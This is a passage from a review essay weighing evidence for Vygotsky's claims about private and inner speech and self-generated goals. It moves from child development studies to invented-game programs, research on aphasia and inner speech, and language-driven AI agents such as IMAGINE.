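Children also seem to treat needless effort as a sign of play. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children three stories, each about a pair of characters. In one, a character ran straight to a box while another hopped in a circle to reach it. When asked who was playing, 14 children picked the inefficient character every time, and 9 more did so in two of the three stories.

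These experiments have limits as evidence about where goals come from. The adult chose the target, and the researchers put down the spiral hoping children would use it, so the children mostly added a rule to someone else's goal. Hide-and-seek with one drawer ends almost immediately, so a child might choose twelve drawers just to make the game last. The word "play" made the difference, so the results may partly reflect what children think the word means, as Chu and Schulz acknowledge.

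Still, the experimenter did not mention walking backwards or going round five times. The children came up with those rules themselves, much as Vygotsky thought children do when they play. We don't know whether they put the rules into words first. Chu and Schulz suggest that later studies could ask children to report their plans, though a child who can describe her plan afterwards may not have made it in words.

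### Do odd goals pay off?

Chu and Schulz conclude that neither practical rewards nor the reward of learning fully explains human play, and suggest that children may enjoy the thinking that play makes them do. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) builds on this to argue more broadly that even foolish or impossible goals are useful, because a goal contains information that helps people think.

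A child who decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor, for example, immediately has specific problems to solve. She needs to know which chairs will hold her and how far apart they can be, and she can reject a plan that leaves a gap she can't jump. She would have had much less to go on if someone had told her to think of something interesting about the furniture. She may discover that a cushion makes a good stepping stone and later use that idea for something else. Other children can copy the idea without caring about her game. Chu and colleagues think ideas that spread and change in this way help drive cultural evolution.

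For a goal to guide thinking like this, people have to stick with it. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that both adults and children aged four to six kept to a goal they had chosen even when an easier alternative was available. This fits the argument, but it also shows that commitment can make people less efficient. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which people set off for one of two equally distant targets and were then knocked off course. They typically kept heading for the first target even when they had ended up closer to the other.

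Odd goals plausibly help people think, but showing this would take a different kind of experiment. Molinaro and Collins say we know very little about how inventive goals help people acquire useful skills. Researchers could give several groups of children the same materials for the same length of time. One group would invent odd goals, a second would be given the first group's goals, and a third would explore with no goal. All the children would then face a new practical problem, such as getting a toy down from a high shelf. If Chu and colleagues are right, the first two groups should make more workable plans than the third, even when their games involved quite different movements from those the problem requires. If the games help only when the movements are similar, ordinary practice would explain the benefit. And if children do better with their own goals than with borrowed ones, choosing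 the goal must matter too, perhaps because it makes them try harder.

Equal results in all the groups would suggest that odd goals are fun but not especially useful. Play could partly be a by-product of abilities that are useful elsewhere. For instance, dolphins that blow nets of bubbles to catch fish sometimes blow bubbles when there are no fish. The claim about culture is harder to test, because people remember the silly projects that turned out to be useful and forget the rest.

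### Invented games as scoring programs

None of this work explains in detail what a newly invented goal consists of. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking adults to invent games. Each participant explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then made up a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants typed any setup, the rules and the scoring into separate boxes, and could play the game and revise it. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear descriptions, games that broke the instructions and two games that were too complicated to model, which left 98 games.

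They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. In the program for a game of throwing balls into a bin, a throw counts if three things happen in order: the player holds a ball, the ball moves while nobody is holding it, and the ball comes to rest in the bin. The scoring rule might give one point for each such throw. A second program checks a recording of the player's actions for these events and calculates the score. It therefore works as a goal-achievement reward function, but it can check the order of events as well as the final scene. Many games need this. If the ball has to bounce off the wall first, for example, seeing it in the bin doesn't show whether the player succeeded or just put it there. Abel and Ho describe a related mathematical result: for some ways of sorting strategies into acceptable and unacceptable, no reward that depends only on the latest state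 can capture the distinction.

Writing the games as programs also showed how much they had in common. Davidson and colleagues found 126 building blocks, such as "the player holds the object at some point", when they ignored which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People mostly combined familiar parts and occasionally added an unusual one. They also used common sense about objects. Many invented games that involved stacking blocks, but nobody invented one that involved stacking balls.

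The researchers next built a model that generates new games. To judge how good a game is, they described it with 89 numbers, including its length, whether any of its conditions are redundant, and whether players had ever managed the actions it calls for. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get what they call a fitness score. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged versions of each human-made game by replacing a random part with random code. Training adjusted the weights so that the originals scored higher than the damaged versions.

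The model then searches for games with high scores. It keeps an archive with 2,000 slots, each for a different kind of game, such as one with a setup stage and two types of throwing. It starts with randomly generated programs. At each step, it takes a game from the archive and changes part of it or splices in a piece of another game. It keeps the new game if that game's slot is empty or holds a game with a lower score. The human games fit into only 47 slots, so most of the archive consists of kinds of game that no participant invented.

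A separate group of 100 people rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. On seven five-point scales, including fun, creativity and how human-like a game seemed, they gave similar ratings to human games and to model games from the same slots. Model games from slots with no human example scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on human-likeness and about one point lower on fun and ease of understanding. In one of them, the player throws golf balls into a bin and then loses four points for every ball that lands there. Each part of that game makes sense alone, but a person who wanted the balls in the bin would not have combined them.

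Davidson and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the first set of model games indistinguishable from the human ones. The raters often disagreed with each other, so the study could have missed modest differences. The model also did best when it stayed close to what people had already done. Games with higher fitness scores were rated more fun but less creative, which fits poorly with a theory of how people come up with new goals. The researchers, rather than the model, supplied the building blocks.

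### Combining goals without a spoken language

The curiosity view comes closest to Vygotsky's in how it explains the making of new goals. If people make them by recombining parts of old ones, as these games suggest, then goals are compositional, which means that a goal's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together. Sentences also work this way, and IMAGINE relies on this when it swaps words to form a new goal. But the parts of a goal do not have to be words. Davidson and colleagues took their approach from the "language of thought" tradition in cognitive science, which holds that people think in a mental code with its own symbols and rules, separate from any spoken language.

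Abel and Ho explain why people would need some code of this kind. A rat might know one route to a big piece of cheese by way of a small blue piece on one side, and another by way of a small pink piece on the other. If it wants all three pieces, averaging the two routes could take it straight to the big piece and make it miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Abel and Ho therefore distinguish the form of a goal, which they call its syntax, from its meaning. On the account they discuss, the meaning is an ordering of possible behaviours from better to worse.

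Two goals can have much the same meaning but different forms. Eating out less and cooking at home more lead to similar behaviour, but Abel and Ho point out that the second may be easier to plan for, because you can start by thinking of a dish. This suggests a compromise between the two views. Even if a goal first comes to a child without words, speech might help her put it into a form that is easier to work with.

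The experiments with invented games cannot show which code people use. The participants were adults who had to write their games down in English, so they may well have invented them in English too. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 more goals in a simpler game, where players fire a ball at a chosen angle and power. Using programs for these goals, they identified a player's goal from her shots more often than chance, with up to eight goals to choose from. This step did not use the player's description of her goal, but they had based the programs on such descriptions. Any other accurate way of scoring the shots would have worked as well, whether or not it resembled anything in the player's mind.

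Davidson and colleagues say that their building blocks for goals may not match the ones people use, and they leave open how children learn to combine simple goals into complex ones. Children who are just learning to talk could provide better evidence. A toddler who does not yet understand "until" or "without" might still keep stacking blocks until the tower falls, or cross a rug without stepping on the stripes. If she does this without copying anyone, she can probably combine the parts of a goal before she has the words for it. If such goals appear only once she understands the words, that would support Vygotsky's view, though the goals and the understanding could both depend on another ability that develops at the same age.

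## Does talking to oneself direct behaviour?

Vygotsky and Luria believed that people who lose their language through brain damage also lose the ability to form an intention and carry it out step by step. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review later research on such people and reach the opposite conclusion. They defend the communicative view, which holds that people form goals and plans by thinking and use language to share them with others.

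People with severe aphasia may be unable to express their thoughts in words or understand what others say. Yet some of them can still do arithmetic, make plans, find their way around, work out cause and effect, and judge what another person believes. Researchers checked that the damage affected these patients' vocabulary and grammar, not just their hearing or control of the mouth. Other patients have trouble with thinking as well as language, which Fedorenko and colleagues attribute to damage in neighbouring parts of the brain. Even so, a few people who plan well without language are enough to refute the claim that planning requires it.

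Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Researchers first find the areas of a person's brain that respond more to sentences than to a similar task without language. Those areas stay largely inactive while the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems, holds things in memory or thinks about what someone else believes, and other areas handle these tasks instead. Good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have nearly typical language along with an intellectual disability.

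Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features one would expect of a tool for communication. Common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. Many words have several meanings, which would be odd in a code for private thought but does little harm in conversation, because the listener can usually tell which meaning the speaker intends.

If they are right, the girl who announces that she will make a bridge may have planned it without words. But most of the evidence on aphasia comes from adults who had used language for decades before they lost it. A child might learn to plan through speech and later be able to plan without it. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their firmest claim to mature brains, and call the evidence on language's role in development "complex and controversial".

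They do give reasons to doubt that children are different. Language and reasoning already use separate brain areas by about the age of four. Some deaf children grow up with little access to any language, spoken or signed, and can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. However, private speech begins at about two, and nobody knows how the language areas change before the age of three, because toddlers are hard to scan. These deaf children are also slower to develop some kinds of reasoning, perhaps because words help children to reason, or perhaps because a child who can't follow conversation misses a lot of information.

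Vygotsky's claim that self-talk directs behaviour can be true even if people can plan without language. Most people can add up a long bill in their heads but do it better on paper. Talking to oneself could help in the same way, and the best people to test this on are those who can talk.

### Do children talk to themselves more when a task is hard?

In a typical study, a researcher gives a child a puzzle, films her and sorts what she says. A remark counts as social if she looks at someone, touches them, uses their name or is carrying on a conversation. Everything else counts as private speech, which can include a remark she meant for her mother but made without looking up.

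Vygotsky reported that obstacles almost doubled children's self-talk, and later studies partly support this. Beaudichon (1973) gave sequencing problems to 78 children aged five and a half to eight, and found that self-talk rose steadily with difficulty, but only among the five-year-olds. Duncan and Pratt (1997) found that 40 five- and six-year-olds used proportionally more self-talk on hard or unfamiliar problems than on easy or familiar ones. Duncan and Cheyne (2002) found that 58 young adults also talked to themselves more during a difficult computer task, and less as they got used to it.

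Other researchers have found that children talk to themselves most on tasks of medium difficulty. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005) found this in 45 five- and six-year-olds doing the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves rings between pegs to match a model. Behrend and colleagues (1989) found it in two- to five-year-olds doing jigsaws and similar puzzles. This fits the idea that self-talk is most useful in the zone of proximal development, where a child can succeed with some help. The same pattern would also appear if children stopped trying when a puzzle was too hard for them.

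The pattern is less clear in younger children. In Brisbane, 77 three- and four-year-olds copied a Duplo garden of 10 pieces and a harder Duplo house of 15. Counting remarks to other people, they made 5.4 remarks a minute while building the garden and 7.7 while building the house. The increase in private speech alone was small enough that it could have been due to chance. On the house, the children talked to themselves more audibly and judged their own work about twice as often, with remarks like "that's good". Planning remarks hardly changed, from 0.77 a minute on the garden to 0.81 on the house. When the same children sorted cards on a tablet, the harder rule made them talk more to the adults but not to themselves.

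So children often talk more when a task is difficult, though the extra talk isn't always private speech. In the Brisbane children, it was mainly comments on work already done. A child who says "that's good" may be checking her progress towards a goal, but she isn't saying what to do next.

### Do the children who talk do better?

Fernyhough and Fradley found that children who used more self-guiding speech did better on the puzzles they were solving at the time, but no better on later ones. Bivens and Berk (1990) observed schoolchildren doing mathematics over several years and linked self-talk about the task to later gains in mathematics. Both results can be true, since a puzzle session is much shorter than a school year, but they make it hard to say whether self-talk helps children learn or only helps them with the task at hand.

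What children say seems to matter more than how much they say. *Maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use in preschool children* (Wall, Mulvihill and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work from the same Brisbane project in which preschoolers who made more planning and encouraging remarks built more accurately, while those who talked more about unrelated things built less accurately. But the researchers counted "first I need to put on the blue door" and "it's gonna be easy for me" in the same category, so some of what they call planning talk is confidence. A child may say it will be easy because she has already noticed that she builds well.

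Rivera Valdez and López Cortés (2024), in *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, gave the Tower of London planning task to 62 Mexican preschoolers, mostly aged five and six. They told the children that some people like to talk aloud during the task and that they could too. Children who whispered or moved their lips more tended to score higher and finish faster, while those who talked more to others tended to score lower and take longer. Vygotsky would expect this if quieter speech is a more advanced tool. But older preschoolers may both plan better and talk more quietly, so age could produce the same pattern even if whispering had no effect.

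Correlations between self-talk and performance are weak evidence here because how hard a child finds the task affects both. A child who finds a puzzle hard may talk to herself because she is struggling, and still do worse than a silent child who finds it easy. In the Brisbane experiment, 25 of the 77 children had difficulties with attention or language. They talked more than the others while building with Duplo, and built the harder house less accurately. Their difficulties could explain both results, so the averages don't show that talking made them less accurate.

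Self-talk can also appear more helpful than it is. A child with a large vocabulary may say more useful things and also be better at puzzles, without one causing the other. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing the same child across different puzzles, but she might still talk more on one puzzle because she already has an idea of how to solve it.

### Does the talk go silent?

There is good evidence that self-talk becomes quieter with age. Winsler and Naglieri (2003) studied 2,156 people aged 5 to 17 as they solved problems. Older participants were less likely to talk aloud and more likely to whisper, mutter, or say afterwards that they had talked silently. The researchers compared different people at each age, but studies that followed the same children over several years show a similar change.

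Older children talk aloud to themselves less, but that doesn't prove that the speech continues inside the head. They may have learned that talking to yourself looks strange, or they may find the tasks easier. *Inner Speech* points out that a silent child could be using inner speech all the time, and that a talkative child may have little inner speech to use instead.

People who silently repeat a list of words tend to mix up the ones that sound alike, so these mistakes are a sign of silent naming. The same review reports that children who used more self-guiding speech on the Tower of London also showed this effect more strongly in a memory test. Talking through a puzzle and silently naming things to remember may therefore both be part of a general shift towards using words. Children typically start to make these mistakes at about seven, roughly when Vygotsky thought private speech became silent.

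Very young children can hold the sounds of words in mind, perhaps by 18 months, before private speech is common. If inner speech means only this ability, it can't have come from private speech. *Inner Speech* answers that Vygotsky was explaining how children come to use words to guide themselves, not how they first become able to remember words.

### Do parents supply the words?

If children's self-talk has a social origin, as Vygotsky claimed, it should depend on the conversations they have had. Wall and colleagues tested a version of this with 70 Australian children aged three to five and their mothers. The mothers filled in a questionnaire about their parenting, and the children built the Duplo garden and house. Sixty-six of the children said at least one thing to themselves that the researchers could understand.

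Psychologists call parents authoritative when they are warm, responsive and encouraging of independence. Mothers whose descriptions of themselves fit this style more closely tended to have children who used a larger share of their private speech for planning and encouragement. The correlation was modest, at 0.31 after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with the number of planning remarks per minute was weaker, at 0.24.

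Wall and colleagues calculated about 40 correlations between kinds of speech and parenting styles, and only these two passed the usual significance test. With that many correlations, about two would probably pass by chance. The result is more believable because several earlier studies linked responsive mothers to children with more task-relevant or quieter self-talk, though Wall and colleagues did not find the link with quieter speech.

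Even a reliable correlation would not show what causes what. A mother may find it easier to be patient with a child who plans and says "I can do this" than with one who shouts that it's too difficult. Parents and children also share genes, which could influence both the mother's behaviour and the child's. The researchers did not record what the mothers said, so they could not check whether the children had taken over their mothers' words or, as Vygotsky and Luria's own account suggests, had begun to address their requests for help to themselves.

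### Keeping the mouth busy

Levina tried to test whether self-talk matters by telling children to keep quiet, but this may simply have upset them. Researchers now use a gentler method called verbal interference, in which participants keep repeating a word during a task so that they can't easily talk to themselves, aloud or silently. In a comparison condition, they do something equally distracting without words, such as tapping a foot. If they do worse while repeating the word than while tapping, they were probably using words to do the task.

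Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) tried this with children aged seven to ten on the Tower of London puzzle. In their first experiment, repeating a word impaired performance no more than the comparison task did. The researchers suspected that the children were moving rings without planning, so they changed the procedure to make the children plan ahead. The children then did worse when they had to repeat a word. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the children who talked to themselves most in the comparison condition also showed the largest drop in performance when they had to repeat a word.

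This is some of the best evidence that children's self-talk helps them plan, because the researchers controlled whether the children could use it. The evidence is limited, though, because the effect appeared only after the researchers changed the procedure, and the explanation for the first failure came after the fact. The children were also older than those who talk to themselves most, and repeating a word blocks silent speech as well as private speech.

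Researchers can also tell people what to say and see whether it helps. Kray, Eber and Karbach (2008) asked people of various ages to switch between two simple tasks. Naming the next task aloud helped, especially for children and older adults. Because the experimenters chose the words, this shows that speech can steer a child's behaviour, but not that children's own remarks normally do.

There is much more research on adults. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 papers on verbal interference, leaving out those that focused on children or patients. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that are easy to name, do mental arithmetic and remind themselves what they should be doing. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about detailed images, combining different kinds of information or working out what other people think.

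Reminders are the most relevant of these to self-direction. In one kind of experiment, people alternate between adding and subtracting. Repeating a word makes this harder when they have to remember which operation comes next, but not when a plus or minus sign tells them. Inner speech seems to help people keep the current goal in mind. The researcher chose the goal in these experiments, so they don't show that people use words to choose goals.

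These results seem to conflict with brain scans that show little activity in the language areas. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some of the behavioural effects may not come from those areas. Repeating a word also occupies the areas that control the mouth, which are separate from those that handle grammar and meaning. The two sets of findings are compatible if words are a useful but not essential way to keep track of a plan.

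### Adults with little inner speech

If people can manage without words, adults who rarely talk to themselves silently should do many tasks as well as anyone else. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They chose both groups from 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they work through problems by silently talking to themselves. The groups were similar in age, sex and education.

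Everyone did four tasks. They remembered lists of five written words in order, and judged whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They also alternated between adding and subtracting 3, sometimes with a sign or colour showing which to do and sometimes with no cue. In the fourth task, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People usually take longer to see that two different cats are different than to tell a cat from a dog, and Nedergaard and Lupyan thought this might be because the word "cat" comes to mind for both cats.

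| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right place, unrelated lists | 4.19 of 5 | 3.69 of 5 | Yes |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, such as "sock" and "clock" | 92% correct | 84% correct | Yes |
| Switching between adding and subtracting, no cue | 94.6% correct | 93.2% correct | No |
| Comparing silhouettes | 95.6% correct | 95.5% correct | No |

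The group with less inner speech did worse on the two tasks that depend most on the sounds of words. The differences largely disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during these tasks, which suggests that using speech mattered more than whether it was silent. In the silhouette task, both groups slowed by a similar amount when the two animals were of the same kind.

The switching result matters most for Vygotsky's theory, because switching is the task in which people have to direct themselves. Verbal interference disrupts uncued switching, yet people with little inner speech switched about as fast and accurately as the others. They may have found another way to keep track, such as picturing the sign or counting on their fingers. If so, inner speech is a common tool for self-direction but not the only one. The study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so inner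 speech may still give a small advantage.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech, starting a debate over whether anyone lacks it entirely. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the experiments are useful but says they don't show that such people exist. Many people in the group with low inner speech reported having some. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) argues that both sides misjudge what kind of evidence the question needs, because anendophasia is an experience and not a theoretical construct. The comparison of self-direction doesn't depend on the answer, because if inner speech were essential to self-direction, having much less of it should still make a noticeable difference.

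This may not apply to children, because the adults had decades to find other methods and nobody knows how much they talked to themselves at age four.

### Sentries, Batman and Tools of the Mind

Vygotsky thought that children control themselves better in play, because a role brings rules with it. In the 1940s, Zinaida Manuilenko tested this by asking Soviet children aged three to seven to stand still for as long as they could, either with no role or while playing a sentry on guard. They generally stood still for longer as sentries. The role made the most difference to those of about four to six, while the oldest could stand still for a long time either way.

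The sentries also stood still longer when their playmates were in the room, so having an audience may have helped as much as having a role. Smirnova and Gudareva repeated the experiment in Russia in the early 2000s and found that children stood still for much less time than Manuilenko's children had at the same age. Some educators attribute the difference to a decline in pretend play, but two studies sixty years apart could differ for many other reasons, including how willing the children were to obey an unfamiliar adult.

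White and colleagues (2017) tested a similar idea with 180 four- and six-year-olds. The children did a dull computer task and could stop at any time to play a game on a tablet. Some asked themselves whether they were working hard. Others dressed up as a character such as Batman and asked, "Is Batman working hard?" The children in costume worked at the task longest. Pretending seems to have helped them, but an adult had also given them the question to repeat and, as in Manuilenko's experiment, the goal to pursue.

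Elena Bodrova and Deborah Leong based Tools of the Mind, a programme for preschools and kindergartens, on Vygotsky's work. The programme puts both ideas into practice. Teachers encourage children to talk themselves through tasks and give them long periods of pretend play. Before playing, each child plans by saying what she will do and drawing it, and she adds some writing as she gets older. A girl might draw herself as a vet, and the teacher can remind her of the drawing if she strays from the plan.

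In an early study, Diamond and colleagues (2007) compared 147 children from low-income families who had attended either Tools classrooms or classrooms using another new curriculum. The Tools children did better on tests that required them to hold back an automatic response, especially on the harder versions. But the researchers had not given these tests at the start, so they couldn't measure how much each group improved.

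Larger trials of Tools have had mixed results. Blair and Raver (2014) randomly assigned 29 American schools, with 759 kindergarten children, to use Tools or carry on as usual. They found small gains in attention, self-control and schoolwork, with larger gains in high-poverty schools. Diamond and colleagues (2019) reported clear benefits in a trial with 351 Canadian kindergarteners. But Nesbitt and Farran (2021) found no benefit for self-control or achievement in a trial with nearly 900 children in 60 American preschool classrooms. Solomon and colleagues (2018) found no overall benefit for self-control in Canadian preschoolers, though children with marked attention problems may have gained.

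The children's age could explain some of this, because the clearest successes were in kindergartens and the clearest failures in preschools. The quality of teaching and of the comparison schools also varied. These trials matter for choosing a curriculum, but they provide little evidence about private speech. Tools changes many things at once, so a success doesn't show that self-talk was responsible, and a failure may mean only that the programme did not change how children talked to themselves.

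### How Vygotsky's five claims have fared

The claim that private speech has a social origin is plausible but poorly tested. Children learn their words from other people, so private speech must be partly social, but Vygotsky also claimed that the habit of directing oneself with words grows out of conversation. The parenting correlations fit that idea, but they are small and the influence could run in either direction.

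The evidence that self-talk directs behaviour is better. Blocking speech makes it harder for schoolchildren to plan ahead and for adults to remember what they should be doing next. The effect depends on the task, and people can direct themselves without words. Vygotsky was probably right that self-talk can guide behaviour, but wrong that people with aphasia cannot carry out a plan. The evidence is still mainly correlational for children of three or four, who talk to themselves the most.

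Self-talk often increases as a task gets harder, but tends to fall again when the task is too hard. In preschoolers, conversation may increase instead. Later studies do not typically find the near doubling that Vygotsky reported.

Private speech becomes quieter, and many people go on to use inner speech. Vygotsky's claim that speech changes its structure as it becomes silent has much less support. Adults' reports of their inner speech vary widely, from full conversations to clipped phrases, which counts against his view that inner speech always leaves out the subject.

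Almost none of this research tests whether language generates new goals. Adults set the goals, such as copying a model Duplo house, matching a target in the Tower of London or standing still as a sentry. Krafft and Berk (1998) came closer by watching preschoolers during ordinary activities. The children talked to themselves more in pretend play and other open-ended activities than in tasks with a set goal. So private speech is common when children choose what to do, but it could be describing their choices, helping them stick to a plan or giving them ideas. In Tools of the Mind, children put their own goals into words as play plans, but the trials measured self-control and schoolwork, not whether the children came up with different games.

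Verbal interference could test the claim more directly. Researchers could give children blocks with no model to copy, and have some repeat a word and others tap a foot while deciding what to build. If words help to create goals, the foot-tapping children, who can still talk to themselves, should have more new ideas, not just stick to their plans better. For now, the most direct evidence that speech can give a child a new goal is Vygotsky's story of the boy with the broken pencil.

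## Agents built on Vygotsky's view

Robotics researchers took an interest in Vygotsky about twenty years before IMAGINE. Dautenhahn and Billard (1999), in *Studying robot social cognition within a developmental psychology framework*, contrasted Piaget's picture of the child as a solitary thinker with Vygotsky's of the child in society. They thought Vygotsky offered a promising guide for building robots, and described one that learned a very simple language from a teacher. Zlatev (2001), in *The epigenesis of meaning in human beings, and possibly in robots*, asked whether a robot could ever use language meaningfully. He offered a thought experiment to support his conjecture that a robot might do so if it had a humanlike body and developed much as a child does, learning first from physical contact with the world, then from social contact and finally from language.

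Other researchers built physical robots that they hoped would develop mental abilities through long contact with human caregivers. Lindblom and Ziemke, in *Social Situatedness*, describe two of these robots, Cog and Infanoid, which had heads, arms and hands of roughly human size. Lindblom and Ziemke also complain that few researchers with ideas like Vygotsky's mentioned him, and that some had taken only the parts of his theory that suited them.

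In *Towards a Vygotskyan Cognitive Robotics*, Mirolli and Parisi (2011) make self-talk central to their version of Vygotsky's theory. They propose that a child who talks to herself is using words on herself as other people have used them on her. They had tested part of this idea on a small neural network with two halves. One half learned to respond to objects with the right actions, and the other learned to imitate words. Further training linked the halves, so that the network could name an object it perceived and act correctly when it heard a name.

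Each object produced a pattern of activity in the first half of the network. When the network also received the right name, the patterns for objects of the same kind became more alike, and those for different kinds became less alike. This made it easier for the network to pick the right action. The same happened when the network generated the name, either as an audible word or as an internal signal.

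The network got better at recognising things, but it did not choose any goals. Mirolli and Parisi think most of the benefits of self-talk need only labels, such as "food" or "red", and no grammar. IMAGINE needs more than labels, because it can only make a new goal by swapping words in a sentence.

Mirolli and Parisi also think that words help with self-control, and cite as one example an experiment with chimpanzees by Boysen and colleagues (1996). A chimp saw two bowls of candy and received the one it did not point to. The chimps never learned to point to the smaller amount, but when the experimenters replaced the candy with written numerals the chimps already knew, they soon learned to point to the lower number. The symbols seem to have made the temptation easier to resist. However, the experimenters supplied the symbols, so the chimps were not guiding themselves with their own words.

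### Language received and language produced

In 2022, Colas and colleagues argued that AI researchers had lost track of this work over the previous decade, and proposed Vygotskian autotelic agents. They contrasted these with agents in the tradition of Piaget, which form their goals only from curiosity and their experience of the physical world. For example, a robot arm that knocks a block off the table might then try to do it again. A Vygotskian agent can do this too, and it also hears people describe, explain and advise, and learns to produce such language for itself.

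Colas and colleagues then distinguish between using other people's language and producing one's own. Suppose someone repeatedly tells a robot to grasp red things. Training will push its policy to respond to colour, because colour determines which grasps earn a reward. If the robot has also learned to put green things on the table, it may be able to put red things there without practice. Language has changed how the robot deals with objects, but the robot still needs someone to give it a sentence. Colas and colleagues do not consider such an agent autonomous until it can produce its own sentences.

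Colas and colleagues found four kinds of program that produce what they call inner speech. Some describe what the agent has done, some break a task into steps, some give explanations and some propose goals. They use the term "inner speech" in two ways. It can mean complete sentences that one part of the agent passes to another, or the internal activity of a program that has learned to produce sentences, even if the agent never uses the sentences themselves. The second meaning is so broad that it is hard to say what would not count, which is also a problem with Fernyhough's condensed inner speech.

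The proposal also draws on three philosophers. Daniel Dennett suggested that mere exposure to language reorganises the brain, and Colas and colleagues use his idea to explain what agents gain from other people's words. They turn to Peter Carruthers and Andy Clark to explain what agents gain from producing words themselves. Carruthers thinks inner speech lets separate parts of the mind share information, and Clark thinks language can turn a hard problem into an easier one. Clark's idea fits IMAGINE best, because it is easy to change a word in a sentence, while it would be difficult to invent a sensible new outcome by changing the numbers that represent each object's position and size.

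Colas and colleagues take the idea of internalisation from Vygotsky. They describe a child building a model of the people who help her, so that she can give herself similar help when they are away. In this version of internalisation, children take over what adults say to them rather than redirecting their own requests for help to themselves.

### One episode in IMAGINE

Colas and colleagues had published IMAGINE two years earlier, and the 2022 proposal uses it as a leading example. Each scene contains three objects from a list of ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The agent receives numbers for each object's type, position, colour and size rather than an image. It can move around, grasp objects and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow with food or water, but plants only with water.

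A simple grammar describes the 256 goals that the agent can achieve in this world. Each description begins with "go", "grasp" or "grow", as in "go bottom left", "grasp any blue thing" and "grow green animal". The social partner is a fixed program that can describe 192 of these outcomes but not the other 64.

The agent starts each episode by picking a sentence as its goal. At the very beginning it knows no sentences, so it uses random numbers instead. Once goal imagination is on, it draws equally from sentences it has heard and sentences it has made up. If it picks "grasp green tree", the partner puts a green tree in the scene along with some random objects. If the goal begins with "grow", the partner also adds a suitable supply.

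To act, the agent first uses one network to turn the sentence into a list of 100 numbers. Its policy then uses these numbers and the state of the scene to choose each movement. An untrained agent will probably miss the tree, but it might bump into a red door and grip it.

At the end of the episode, the partner looks at the final scene and gives every true description of it that it can, including "you grasp red door". The agent deletes the word "you" and stores "grasp red door" as a goal it can choose later, which turns someone else's description into an instruction to itself. The partner never tells the agent what to do or rewards it.

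These descriptions also train the goal-achievement reward function. The agent records "grasp red door" as true of the final scene, and every other sentence it knows but did not hear this time as false. From many examples like this, the reward function learns to judge whether a sentence matches a scene, so the agent can check its own success without the partner. By default, this training relies on the partner never leaving out a true description. If a parent is too busy to mention the door, the agent wrongly records the sentence about it as false.

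Finally, the agent trains its policy on its past attempts. It uses hindsight learning, in which the reward function scores each attempt against goals other than the original one.

Several parts of this design come from research on children. The partner provides the objects needed for the goal and adds some distractions, which Colas and colleagues present as a model of Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The partner gives no other help, such as the demonstrations and leading questions in Vygotsky's examples. The agent also starts with the scene already divided into objects, because infants seem to perceive objects very early.

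The use of descriptions comes from research on how parents talk. Colas and colleagues say that parents often describe what a child is doing, but rarely give a command and then a reward, which is how engineers usually train agents to follow language. Mirolli and Parisi instead emphasise that parents are always telling children to wash their hands or not to eat sweets, and they think children learn self-control by giving themselves such orders. Parents both describe and command, so by using descriptions, IMAGINE models only one part of what children hear.

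### How IMAGINE makes up goals

To make a new goal, IMAGINE looks for two known sentences that differ in only one word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" are such a pair, so it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If "grasp green tree" is also a known sentence, it can replace "grasp" with "grow" to get "grow green tree", which the partner never mentions.

The rule ignores what the words mean, so it also produces impossible goals such as "grow red lamp" and some sentences that make no sense. By the end of training, only about 45 per cent of the imagined goals were achievable. Agents tried to make furniture grow by bringing it supplies, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. The comparison is loose, because a child can pretend that the doll has eaten, while the agent gets a reward only if its reward function classifies the furniture as grown.

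Colas and colleagues based word swapping on a theory, associated with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how children learn grammar. According to this theory, toddlers first imitate particular phrases, then notice that some words can replace others. A child who has heard "more juice" and "more milk" might go on to say "more bath". The theory explains how children say new things, and IMAGINE extends it by treating each new sentence as a goal.

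### What imagination added

After training, Colas and colleagues gave the agents 30 attempts at each goal. Agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time on goals the partner had described. On the 64 goals it never mentioned, agents that could imagine goals succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for agents that could not. Imagination made no difference, though, without a second design choice.

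| How the policy handles the scene | Success on unmentioned goals with imagination | Without imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each object separately | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Considers the whole scene at once | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In the first design, a single small network processes each object in turn and the policy combines the results, so anything the network learns about grasping one object carries over to the others, wherever they are in the scene. In the second design, the policy processes all the numbers together and has to learn much more from scratch. Without imagination, processing objects separately raised success from 0.17 to 0.51, a bigger gain than imagination then added. Making up sentences helps only if the agent can already apply what it knows to new combinations.

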